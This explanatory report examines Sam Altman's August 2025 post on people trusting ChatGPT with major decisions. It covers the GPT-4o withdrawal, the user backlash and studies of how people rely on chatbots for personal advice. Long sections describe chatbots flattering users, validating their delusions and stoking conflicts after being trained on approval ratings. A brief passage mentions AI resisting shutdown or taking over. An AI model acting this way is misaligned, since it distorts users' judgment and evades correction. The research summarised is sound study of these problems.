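# Sam Altman's August 2025 post on people trusting ChatGPT with important decisions

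## The GPT-5 launch and what Altman wrote

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language. OpenAI, an American company, released it in November 2022, and by August 2025 about 700 million people used it every week. Its replies come from a trained system called a language model, which OpenAI periodically replaces. When OpenAI did so in August 2025, users protested the loss of the old model, some in terms of grief, and within days the company restored it for paying users. On 10 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a long message on X about the attachment behind the protest. He wrote that he could imagine many people trusting ChatGPT with their most important decisions, that he expected this to happen to some degree, and that it made him uneasy. He said the message was his current thinking and "not yet an official" company position.

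### The launch and the reversal

The old model was GPT-4o, the default for most users and well known for its warm manner. On Thursday 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. According to the release notes, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, old conversations would open in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. There was no notice period, so people returning to a months-old chat found a different model answering. Developers who paid for the models through OpenAI's API kept their access.

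OpenAI cleared out the older models because the menu, with names like o4-mini-high, confused people, and many never left the default. GPT-5 would choose the right variant for each question automatically. On launch day the component that chose the variant broke for several hours, and Altman admitted that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) described users posting the new model's simple errors in mathematics and geography. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported people lamenting the loss of models that had doubled as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, quoted a Reddit user who wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." Others missed a tool they had used for writing and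 role-play. It is hard to tell from the volume of the protest how many people were grieving and how many just had a worse product than the day before.

Altman backed down a day later, on Friday 8 August. He wrote on Reddit "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and promised to bring the model back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. In a longer post on X, which Willison also preserved, he added that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to offer the old models. (Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* puts the decision on Sunday, but Willison recorded the Reddit comment on Friday, six minutes after it appeared.) On 12 August GPT-4o returned to the standard menu for every paying customer, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back, which Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* described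 as abandoning many vulnerable people. The model stayed on the paid menu until OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026 (Small, 2026).

### The post, claim by claim

Reports date Altman's post to either 10 or 11 August. Galbraith, in *OpenAI's Altman admits the way people might use ChatGPT makes him "uneasy"*, dates it to Sunday the 10th. The copies embedded in Windows Central's article and in TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) are dated the 11th, and Kotaku's *ChatGPT Just Became A Live-Service Game* also gives that date. The difference is probably due to time zones, since VentureBeat wrote that the post had gone up "last night", and Sunday evening in California is already Monday in London. Several outlets quote the post at length, and their wording matches Tim Kellogg's near-complete transcription in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*.

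Altman began with people's attachment to a particular model, an emotional bond strong enough that its replacement feels like a loss. He wrote that this attachment was "different and stronger" than what people had felt for earlier kinds of technology, but he gave no measurements to support the comparison. He added that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" the issue for about a year, and that the issue had received little mainstream attention except in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them.

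Altman called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users "depended on in their workflows". He presented the mistake as following from users' attachment to the models, but his apology was directed at people whose working routines were disrupted. He made no specific apology to those who felt they had lost a friend, and turned immediately to the dangers.

Altman first discussed delusion. He wrote that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play but "a small percentage cannot", and that OpenAI does not want its models to reinforce the delusions of someone in a fragile state. He did not specify the percentage. He treated this as the extreme case, where it is "pretty clear what to do", and said that subtler harms worried him more.

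He then writes that OpenAI will generally "treat adult users like adults". He says this sometimes includes pushing back on users to make sure they get "what they really want", whereas people who use the phrase usually mean that a company should give adults what they ask for. Altman does not explain how the model or OpenAI would judge what a user really wants.

Altman writes that many people already treat ChatGPT as something like a therapist or "life coach", whether or not they would put it in those terms, and that many benefit from doing so. This is reliance, which here means regularly using a chatbot's advice to form judgments or choose what to do. The term is neutral. Altman judges reliance by how people's lives go over time. If they get good advice, make progress toward their own goals and grow more satisfied with their lives "over years", he says OpenAI will be proud of the product,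 however heavily they rely on it. If they think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are unknowingly nudged away from their longer-term well-being ("however they define it"), he considers that bad.

Altman also writes that it is bad if someone wants to use ChatGPT less and feels unable to. People can also be dependent on a chatbot without wanting to stop, if it crowds out their own judgment or other people. Altman's test would count this as bad only if the user's own idea of well-being included thinking for oneself or having friends.

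Altman ends the post optimistically, writing that OpenAI has "a good shot at getting this right". This is partly because it has better ways to measure how it is doing than the makers of earlier technologies had, since the product can ask users about progress on their short- and long-term goals. The company can also explain "sophisticated and nuanced issues" to its models. The first reason conflicts with the test, because a user who is drifting without knowing it will tell ChatGPT that all is well. Asking the same person about life satisfaction year after year might expose the drift, since that is a different question from how they feel after a chat. But someone would still need to know how the person would have fared without the chatbot, which conversations with users can't show.

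### The forecast

In the passage that made the headlines, Altman wrote that he could "imagine a future" in which many people "really trust ChatGPT's advice" on their most important decisions. Such a future could be great, he wrote, but it "makes me uneasy". He expected that it "is coming to some degree" and thought that "soon billions of people may be talking to an AI in this way". He said society and OpenAI would both have to work out how to make it "a big net positive".

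Altman gave no date beyond "soon", no threshold and no probability. In saying he could imagine such a future, he only called it possible. The expectation he stated next is a real prediction, but he qualified it with "to some degree", so a modest number of trusting users would satisfy it. His claim about billions of people is bolder but also looser. He wrote only that it "may" happen, and he referred to "an AI" rather than ChatGPT, so users of rival chatbots would count. "In this way" could mean trusting a chatbot with the largest decisions of one's life, or only talking to one as an adviser. Two billion people would be about a quarter of humanity and nearly three times the number who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

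Altman's forecast combines a bold prediction with a cautious one. The bold prediction, about billions of people, was far from coming true in August 2025. The cautious one is hard to get wrong, and by Altman's own account it had already come true among young people.

### What he had said before

He gave that account in May 2025 at the venture-capital firm Sequoia's AI Ascent event, when an audience member asked about cool ways young people use ChatGPT. In the transcript, Sequoia's *LIVE* (2025), Altman first described people who treat it as an operating system, connecting it to their files and keeping complex prompts in their heads, which he called "all cool and impressive". He then said that they also "don't really make life decisions without asking, like, ChatGPT what they should do", and that its memory feature gave it the full context on everyone in their lives. In what he called a gross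 oversimplification, he said older people use ChatGPT in place of Google, people in their twenties and thirties use it as a life adviser, and students use it as an operating system.

Fortune (2025) reported the remarks on 13 May and, consistent with the transcript, applied Altman's praise to the use of ChatGPT as an operating system. PC Gamer's *'They don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT'* reported that he called the life advice cool. His words do not support that, but the reading is understandable because he was answering a question about cool uses and voiced no worry about this one.

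On July 22, Altman spoke at a Federal Reserve conference on capital rules for large banks, where an audience member asked what kept him up at night. He listed three frightening kinds of outcome, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). In the first, a hostile party gets superintelligence before anyone else and uses it as a weapon. In the second, people lose control of an AI that resists being turned off. In the third, the models "accidentally take over the world". Nobody intends harm, but people come to rely on systems they cannot understand, and society veers in a strange direction.

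His short-term example of this last outcome was what OpenAI calls "emotional over-reliance". He said some young people tell ChatGPT everything that is going on, feel they cannot make any decision without doing so, and plan to do whatever it says. "That feels really bad to me," he told the bankers. He called it "a really common thing with young people" but gave no figure, and said OpenAI was studying it. His long-term example was a US president who cannot do better than follow the recommendation of a future ChatGPT and cannot really understand it either.

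This objection could hold even if ChatGPT passed the test he published three weeks later. "Even if ChatGPT gives way better advice than any human therapist", he said in July, something about "collectively deciding" to live as an AI directs feels "bad and dangerous". In the August post, by contrast, he seems to treat good advice and rising life satisfaction as enough, and he mentions his unease without explaining it. The July transcript is probably the best guide to the reason, a worry about where decisions get made that could remain even if every user benefited. He expressed a similar worry about his own care at the same conference, where he called ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors but said he did not want to "entrust my medical fate to ChatGPT with no human doctor in the loop".

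### First reactions

The harshest criticism of the August post came from the games magazine PC Gamer, whose article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI* accused Altman of shifting his company's problem onto society. The article argued that people were making real decisions with an unreliable technology, and that OpenAI should never have assumed a chatbot could serve as a life coach. It also objected that Altman's wish for the model not to reinforce delusion assumed that a model can recognise a deluded user. The magazine saw his reasons for optimism as vague assurances rather than a plan.

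The charge that Altman disowned responsibility is too strong. He defined the "we" who must sort things out as "we as in society, but also we as in OpenAI", and earlier in the post he wrote that the company feels "responsible in how we introduce new technology with new risks". Just before the launch, OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, rather than give them an answer. PC Gamer acknowledged the change but thought it hardly addressed the larger issue. The complaint about the missing plan holds up better, since saying that OpenAI and society share a responsibility doesn't specify what either should do.

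TechRadar's writer agreed with Altman about users' attachment, having watched them flock to the site's live blog during a ChatGPT outage of more than ten hours that June. But he objected to hearing the complaint from a man whose company gains from heavy use, and who was "preaching from the rafters while benefiting from the chaos". Altman's July remarks had met the same suspicion. Woznicki's *People rely too much on ChatGPT* reported that Reddit users took them as marketing, because a warning that young people cannot decide anything without ChatGPT also shows investors how popular the product is. The closest thing to a reply in Altman's post is his test, which counts heavy use as a success only if users' lives improve. His commercial interest in the forecast does not make it false, but it is a good reason to want evidence from outside OpenAI, especially on whether the company can tell how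 its users are faring.

Platformer's columnist, who discloses having a partner who works at the rival company Anthropic, drew lessons for other AI companies. On 2 August about 200 people had gathered in San Francisco for a mock funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had switched off, and the columnist saw this as a preview of what every lab should now expect. The column argued that companies should not shut off a model without warning, unless it risks catastrophic harm, and should give users at least several months to move. It also argued that users should be able to choose their model, or at least know which one is answering, and that a product with 700 million weekly users should change slowly. OpenAI agreed with much of this. It had already promised to show which model was answering, and it pledged the same week to give notice before shutting off models.

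On Thursday 14 August, Altman and other executives had an on-the-record dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco. "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," he said, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. The restaurant was loud, and The Verge heard "totally screwed up". OpenAI had assumed that almost everyone would be happy with an upgrade, and had not considered the parasocial relationships (one-sided bonds, like those of fans with celebrities) that some users had formed with GPT-4o. Altman said he had felt "not an ounce" of grief at losing the model.

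According to Roytburg, Altman said that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT, but Roytburg gives no basis for the estimate. This group is also different from the "small percentage" in the post, who cannot tell fiction from reality. With 700 million weekly users, 1% would be seven million people, and even 0.1% would be 700,000.

Altman distinguished these users from a far larger group, the "hundreds of millions of other people" who had no such relationship but had grown very used to a chatbot that would "validate certain things" and support them in certain ways, according to remarks Barchart reprinted from The Verge. OpenAI was already responding to them. About an hour before the dinner, it had released an update to bring back GPT-4o's "warmth", according to OODA Loop's excerpt of The Verge's report.

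## Attachment to GPT-4o and the dispute over flattery

In his post, Altman linked attachment to flattery only in passing, when he recalled the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The link matters for his test of good reliance because, if people loved GPT-4o for agreeing with them, their protest is poor evidence that it served them well. They lost something real, though, if they valued it for work that GPT-5 did worse or for company they could not find elsewhere.

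### How a chatbot learns to flatter

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. OpenAI then trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. The next stage, reinforcement learning, can lead the model to flatter users. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several measures, called reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. People often like answers that agree with them, so if their approval carries enough weight in the score, the model becomes more likely to agree with them whether or not they are right.

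OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how GPT-4o became more sycophantic. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

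Before launch, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users approved. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

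OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, according to a post on its community forum that reproduces the explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Altman drew much the same distinction in August, between feeling better after a chat and doing better over years. In its fuller account, OpenAI also acknowledged that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year before.

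This update lasted only a few days and was not the GPT-4o that people mourned in August. The version they mourned may still have been too flattering. OpenAI called the restored model "more balanced", but it was comparing that model with a very flattering update.

### What users missed

The protest gathered on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two coders read every post and found relational attachment in 402 (27%), whose writers described GPT-4o as a friend, a partner or a source of comfort. They found practical dependence, which Lai calls "instrumental dependency", in 192 posts (13%), 93 of which also expressed attachment. Users in this second group had built their work around the model and did not necessarily want to stop.

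Attachment was about twice as common as practical dependence. Some users had given their chatbot a name and tied its identity to the underlying model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. A user with a creative business called GPT-4o a partner and described its removal without notice as a huge blow.

Lai also found that 27.7% of posts complaining about losing the choice of model used the language of users' rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The two groups showed no clear difference in talk of friendship and grief. Rights language was most common, at 51.6%, in posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these. Lai concludes that taking away choice was a key catalyst in turning private grievances into a collective protest. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from words occurring together, since someone who writes that a company forced a change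 on them is already close to talking about rights. The complaint about choice would stand even if GPT-4o's responses were flattering, because it concerns how OpenAI made the change.

All these posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had chosen to join a campaign, so the 27% is a share of campaign posts and can't be used to estimate a share of ChatGPT's users.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, searched slightly more broadly, using the model's name, and collected 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X. Naito found attachment in 58 of 74 Japanese posts (78%) but only 29 of 76 English ones (38%). The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the difference to Japanese culture encouraging a more interdependent sense of self, but the study did not measure this or establish who the posters were. The coding may also have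 widened the gap, because Naito put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. That probably doesn't account for all forty points, but 150 posts over two days are weak evidence for a claim about two cultures.

A much larger study, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI and compared opinion before and after each major model release. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release. People complained about losing a familiar companion, but also about broken writing and coding routines and worse performance. Opinion partly recovered with the next model, GPT-5.1, mostly because the anger subsided. Reddit's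 AI forums probably attract keener and more technical users than ChatGPT as a whole, but the sample was not limited to people who had joined the campaign to save GPT-4o.

### A symptom or a reasonable preference

Some people at OpenAI saw the attachment as a safety problem. On 6 November 2025 a member of its technical staff, who posts as Roon, wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." The remark was later deleted, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) quotes it. An aligned model, roughly, is one that reliably acts as its makers intend and in people's interests. On this view, users became devoted to GPT-4o because OpenAI trained it by rewarding answers people liked. Their devotion then makes the fault harder to fix. Naito argues that once users are attached, they experience even a safety change as the loss of a companion, which leaves companies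 and regulators less time to act without a backlash.

The model's defenders reject this as a slur. Wu collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand or claim, 13% objected to stigma, such as the portrayal of users as addicted or delusional. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement; a post could count under two headings. Wu used a language model to classify the posts and has so far checked only its classification of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, so the percentages are approximate. But they suggest that the campaign had several grounds, some of which have little to do with flattery.

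Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist, offered the defenders some support in an interview for *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). She said that people who are socially isolated or neurodivergent could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, or from using it to track their thoughts as they would in a journal. She also said that feeling accepted releases oxytocin and dopamine, and that a chatbot could supply this feeling where no person does. Defenders could argue from this that lonely people may need such acceptance, while critics could respond that flattery also provides it.

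Nobody in this dispute denies that people liked GPT-4o. They disagree about whether liking a chatbot is good evidence that it helps.

### Experiments on flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this directly for advice about personal conflicts. They first put 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For one set of prompts, they chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

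Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or criticised it, as the forum had. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised what they had done.

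In the live conversations, the flattering chatbot made participants 25% more certain that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Certainty rose by 43% in one experiment and 62% in the other, and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after the critical advice and 50% after the flattering advice.

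People still rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that flattering comments make people feel good and that "we're not really aware of these dangers". The findings strongly support one part of the case against GPT-4o, which is that users can sincerely call a chatbot fair and helpful while it is making them worse at judging their own conduct.

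One of the experiments also tested flattery separately from warmth, which people arguing over GPT-4o tend to conflate. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on certainty or willingness to repair, and a warm tone alone did not make people more eager to return. So a company could in principle keep a friendly manner and remove the undue agreement. It is harder to say whether users would still form the same bond, because participants read a single reply, while GPT-4o's admirers had talked to it for months.

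The effects may be smaller than they look, because the experiments had no neutral condition. Participants got either endorsement or disapproval, and part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who became more certain may have been right. The researchers also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and did not follow up to see whether they apologised or how the relationship went.

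### Were the later models colder?

Many users said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times per model with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (a small GPT-5 model). An AI judge then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini.

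Crisis detection, meaning recognition that a user is in danger, did improve, from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 on this measure in the second and third turns, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Advice safety fell from 9.70 to 9.28 because the newer model was more willing to give advice that should have come from a professional. GPT-4o was the more cautious adviser by this measure, which doesn't fit the picture of it as a model that would go along with anything.

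The empathy result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers instructed all three models to "be warm", which could have hidden the difference in default manner that users complained about. Their definition of empathy also includes validation, so a flattering reply might score well. They tested GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5. The judge is a product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked its ratings against those of human experts.

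They also reached the models through the developers' API, where a model can behave differently than it does in the chat interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudo-scientific ideas, and two research assistants graded the replies over 20 turns for flattery, reinforcing delusions, raising the emotional stakes and giving harmful advice. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of this harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. In the chat interface, which the protesters had used, it still showed three times as much as GPT-5.

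The two studies suggest that undue agreement fell more than sympathy did, which supports the view that flattery was part of what people missed. But people also complained about broken routines and lost choice, so flattery can't have been all they missed. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

These results date quickly. When the same researchers tested one API model again after two months, its behaviour had reversed. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The measurements therefore describe models that ChatGPT no longer offers and do not show how much the models of late 2026 flatter users.

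### The retirement

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. In August, Altman had promised "plenty of notice". The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since built that feedback into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users pick a "Friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

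That percentage understates the demand. Free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August, so the share among people who had the option must have been higher. Wu recounts that from September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o daily, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users for ChatGPT as a whole. Altman had reported 800 million weekly users in October, so the true number of daily GPT-4o users may well be several times larger.

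Posting under #Keep4o reached its highest level around GPT-4o's retirement, above the August peak. A week before the retirement, a host of the TBPN podcast told Altman during his appearance that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not address the retirement, but he said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and that people now had to worry about them more. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a user who had written on X that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

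Some users tried to train their own copy of GPT-4o at home, using its answers from the API. According to Wu, on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the model in ChatGPT. The API still offered older versions, the newest from November 2024.

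## How far people rely on chatbots for personal decisions

Altman's forecast is that many people, perhaps billions, will trust a chatbot with their most important decisions. Researchers can test it by separately counting chatbot users, estimating how many conversations concern personal decisions, and examining how much is at stake and whether users want help deciding or want the chatbot to decide for them.

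### The number of users

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's adults by July 2025. OpenAI has since reported an audience of more than 1 billion people in August 2026 (*From asking to doing*, 2026) and 1.2 billion weekly users in September (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). Alphabet said in October that Google's rival app, Gemini, had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land.

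These figures can't simply be added, because many people use both apps and one count is weekly while the other is monthly. Even with no overlap, the total would be only a little over two billion users. Nearly all of them would have to trust a chatbot with major decisions for these two apps alone to reach "billions".

### The share of conversations

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, also studied what people use ChatGPT for. They used a language model to sort 1.58 million messages by topic. The messages came from 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and July 2025. Their paper, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, reports that practical guidance made up 28.3% of all messages and 28.8% of those unrelated to work.

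More than a third of the category is tutoring and teaching, and it also includes how-to questions, fitness tips and ideas for creative projects. Relationships and personal reflection, the category closest to personal advice, accounted for only 1.9% of messages. OpenAI's researchers called this use "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. This smaller category doesn't cover all personal decisions, since a question about changing careers need not involve a relationship.

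OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* drew a bolder conclusion from the same research. It took the 49% of messages classed as "Asking" as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. But "Asking" also includes requests for facts, so the figure doesn't show how many people want advice about their lives.

Kashmir Hill reported a much higher figure for life advice in "A.I. Is His Wingman", published in The New York Times on 29 November 2026. An internal OpenAI document, which the company did not release, put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of those conversations concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. An OpenAI employee shared the document with the newspaper, according to Faisal (2026) in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*.

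The two figures don't show that personal advice rose from 2% of use to 15% in little over a year, because the 2025 study counted messages and the document counted conversations. If someone sends 40 messages about a spreadsheet in one conversation and two about a boyfriend in another, advice makes up about 5% of the messages and half of the conversations. The categories also differ, because "life advice" covers more than relationships and reflection, and at most half of it is interpersonal. The 2025 researchers published their method, but outsiders can't check how OpenAI staff defined or measured the 15%.

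OpenAI's public statistics don't show how far people rely on chatbots for personal decisions, because they have no separate category for life advice. Signals, the regular data series that OpenAI (2026) launched in February, sorts messages into practical guidance, information, writing, technical help, multimedia, self-expression and a remainder. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026. Personal advice may well have become more common, but these figures can't show by how much.

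Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 38,000 of about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, or 6%, sought personal guidance. The conversations came from a random sample of 1 million from March and April 2026, which Anthropic filtered for unique users. It counted only conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, and excluded requests for objective information or general opinions. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

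By this count, relationship guidance made up about 0.7% of Claude conversations, whereas the internal document implies around 7% for ChatGPT. Part of this tenfold gap is probably real, because people use Claude heavily for technical work. Anthropic's strict definition probably explains some of the rest. Another Anthropic study, summarised in *Claude for Affective Use*, found that 2.9% of chats involved emotional support, coaching, companionship or interpersonal advice. The 6% figure includes questions about money and health and leaves out people who only wanted company, so the two figures do not show a doubling.

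### How much is at stake

Much of this advice is about small matters. Hill's article follows Kyle, a hedge-fund worker in his late twenties who uses ChatGPT and Claude for much of his dating life. According to Faisal, Kyle asks them to polish his dating profile and interpret messages from dates, and he gives Claude transcripts of the dates to analyse. Few of the choices involved would be among the most important of his life.

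Anthropic found other users asking Claude questions with far more at stake, about immigration routes, medication doses, infant care and credit card debt. Some said they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, though others may have done so without telling Claude. Anthropic also cited a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found people very likely to follow AI guidance whether the stakes were low or high.

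The companies have doubts about the quality of the advice, particularly on relationships. OpenAI's researchers warned in the internal document that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions instead of resolving them. *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* (Guyot, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge their assistants can stoke tensions by being too categorical. A chatbot usually gets only one side of a quarrel, so it has little basis for a firm judgment about the other person.

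Using an automated grader, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. Users also pushed back most often in relationship conversations. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship cases. On a test built from real conversations in which earlier models had flattered users, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

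*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to make value judgments that weren't really their own or to act against their values. It did not measure how common advice is. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships.

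Some users in these conversations asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and apparently sent what it wrote. Others called the chatbot "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. A few later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, because someone can hand over a decision and still act on accurate beliefs and their own values. On this view, a high rate of deference would support Altman's forecast without showing that his unease was justified.

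### Asking for advice or for a decision

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues), released in September 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on whether people ask chatbots to decide for them. Myra Cheng also led the *Science* experiments on flattering advice. The new study examines "oracle use", in which a person asks a chatbot for a judgment or decision on a subjective personal question rather than for help making their own.

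The researchers divided personal requests into four tasks, each with an oracle role and a non-oracle role. Someone thinking of leaving a job could use a chatbot in all eight roles.

| Task | Oracle request | Non-oracle request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I dread going to work?" | Contextualizer: "What are some common reasons for dreading work?" |
| Judging conduct | Evaluator: "Would it be selfish to quit in the middle of a project?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see quitting in the middle of a project?" |
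| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I quit my job?" | Strategist: "What are my options if I'm unhappy here, and what might follow from each?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write my resignation letter." | Editor: "Make my resignation letter shorter." |

Suppose someone with six months' savings and no other job offer asks a chatbot, "Should I quit my job?" They are asking it to weigh the risk of running out of money against the misery of staying. If it answers yes, it has decided how much each should count. A strategist could use the same facts to suggest asking for a transfer, looking for work while still employed, or quitting and living on the savings, and set out what each could lead to. The person would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

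The labels describe what users ask for, which may differ from what the chatbot gives them. A chatbot can respond to "Should I quit?" with a list of considerations. OpenAI said before the GPT-5 launch that ChatGPT should handle such questions this way. A chatbot can also answer the strategist's question with a recommendation the strategist didn't ask for. Some people who type "Should I quit?" probably only want help thinking it through.

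A request doesn't have to be important to count as oracle use. The researchers' examples include asking for a plan for the evening and for a text message cancelling an arrangement. A rise in oracle use could therefore come entirely from small decisions.

Cheng and colleagues first applied the typology to about 68,000 messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In both, more than 90% of personal questions about understanding or judging something were oracle requests. When people were choosing what to do, about 45% of their questions were oracle requests, so they asked for options slightly more often than for a decision. In the newer collection, from 2026, people under 34 made oracle requests more often than older people. This fits Altman's impression of young people, but it is far from showing that they can't decide anything without ChatGPT.

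Public collections of chats are a poor guide to private use because people may not share their most personal ones. The researchers therefore built a tool that let people upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories, have a language model label the messages, and share only the labels. Fifty-two Americans used it to donate data on 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

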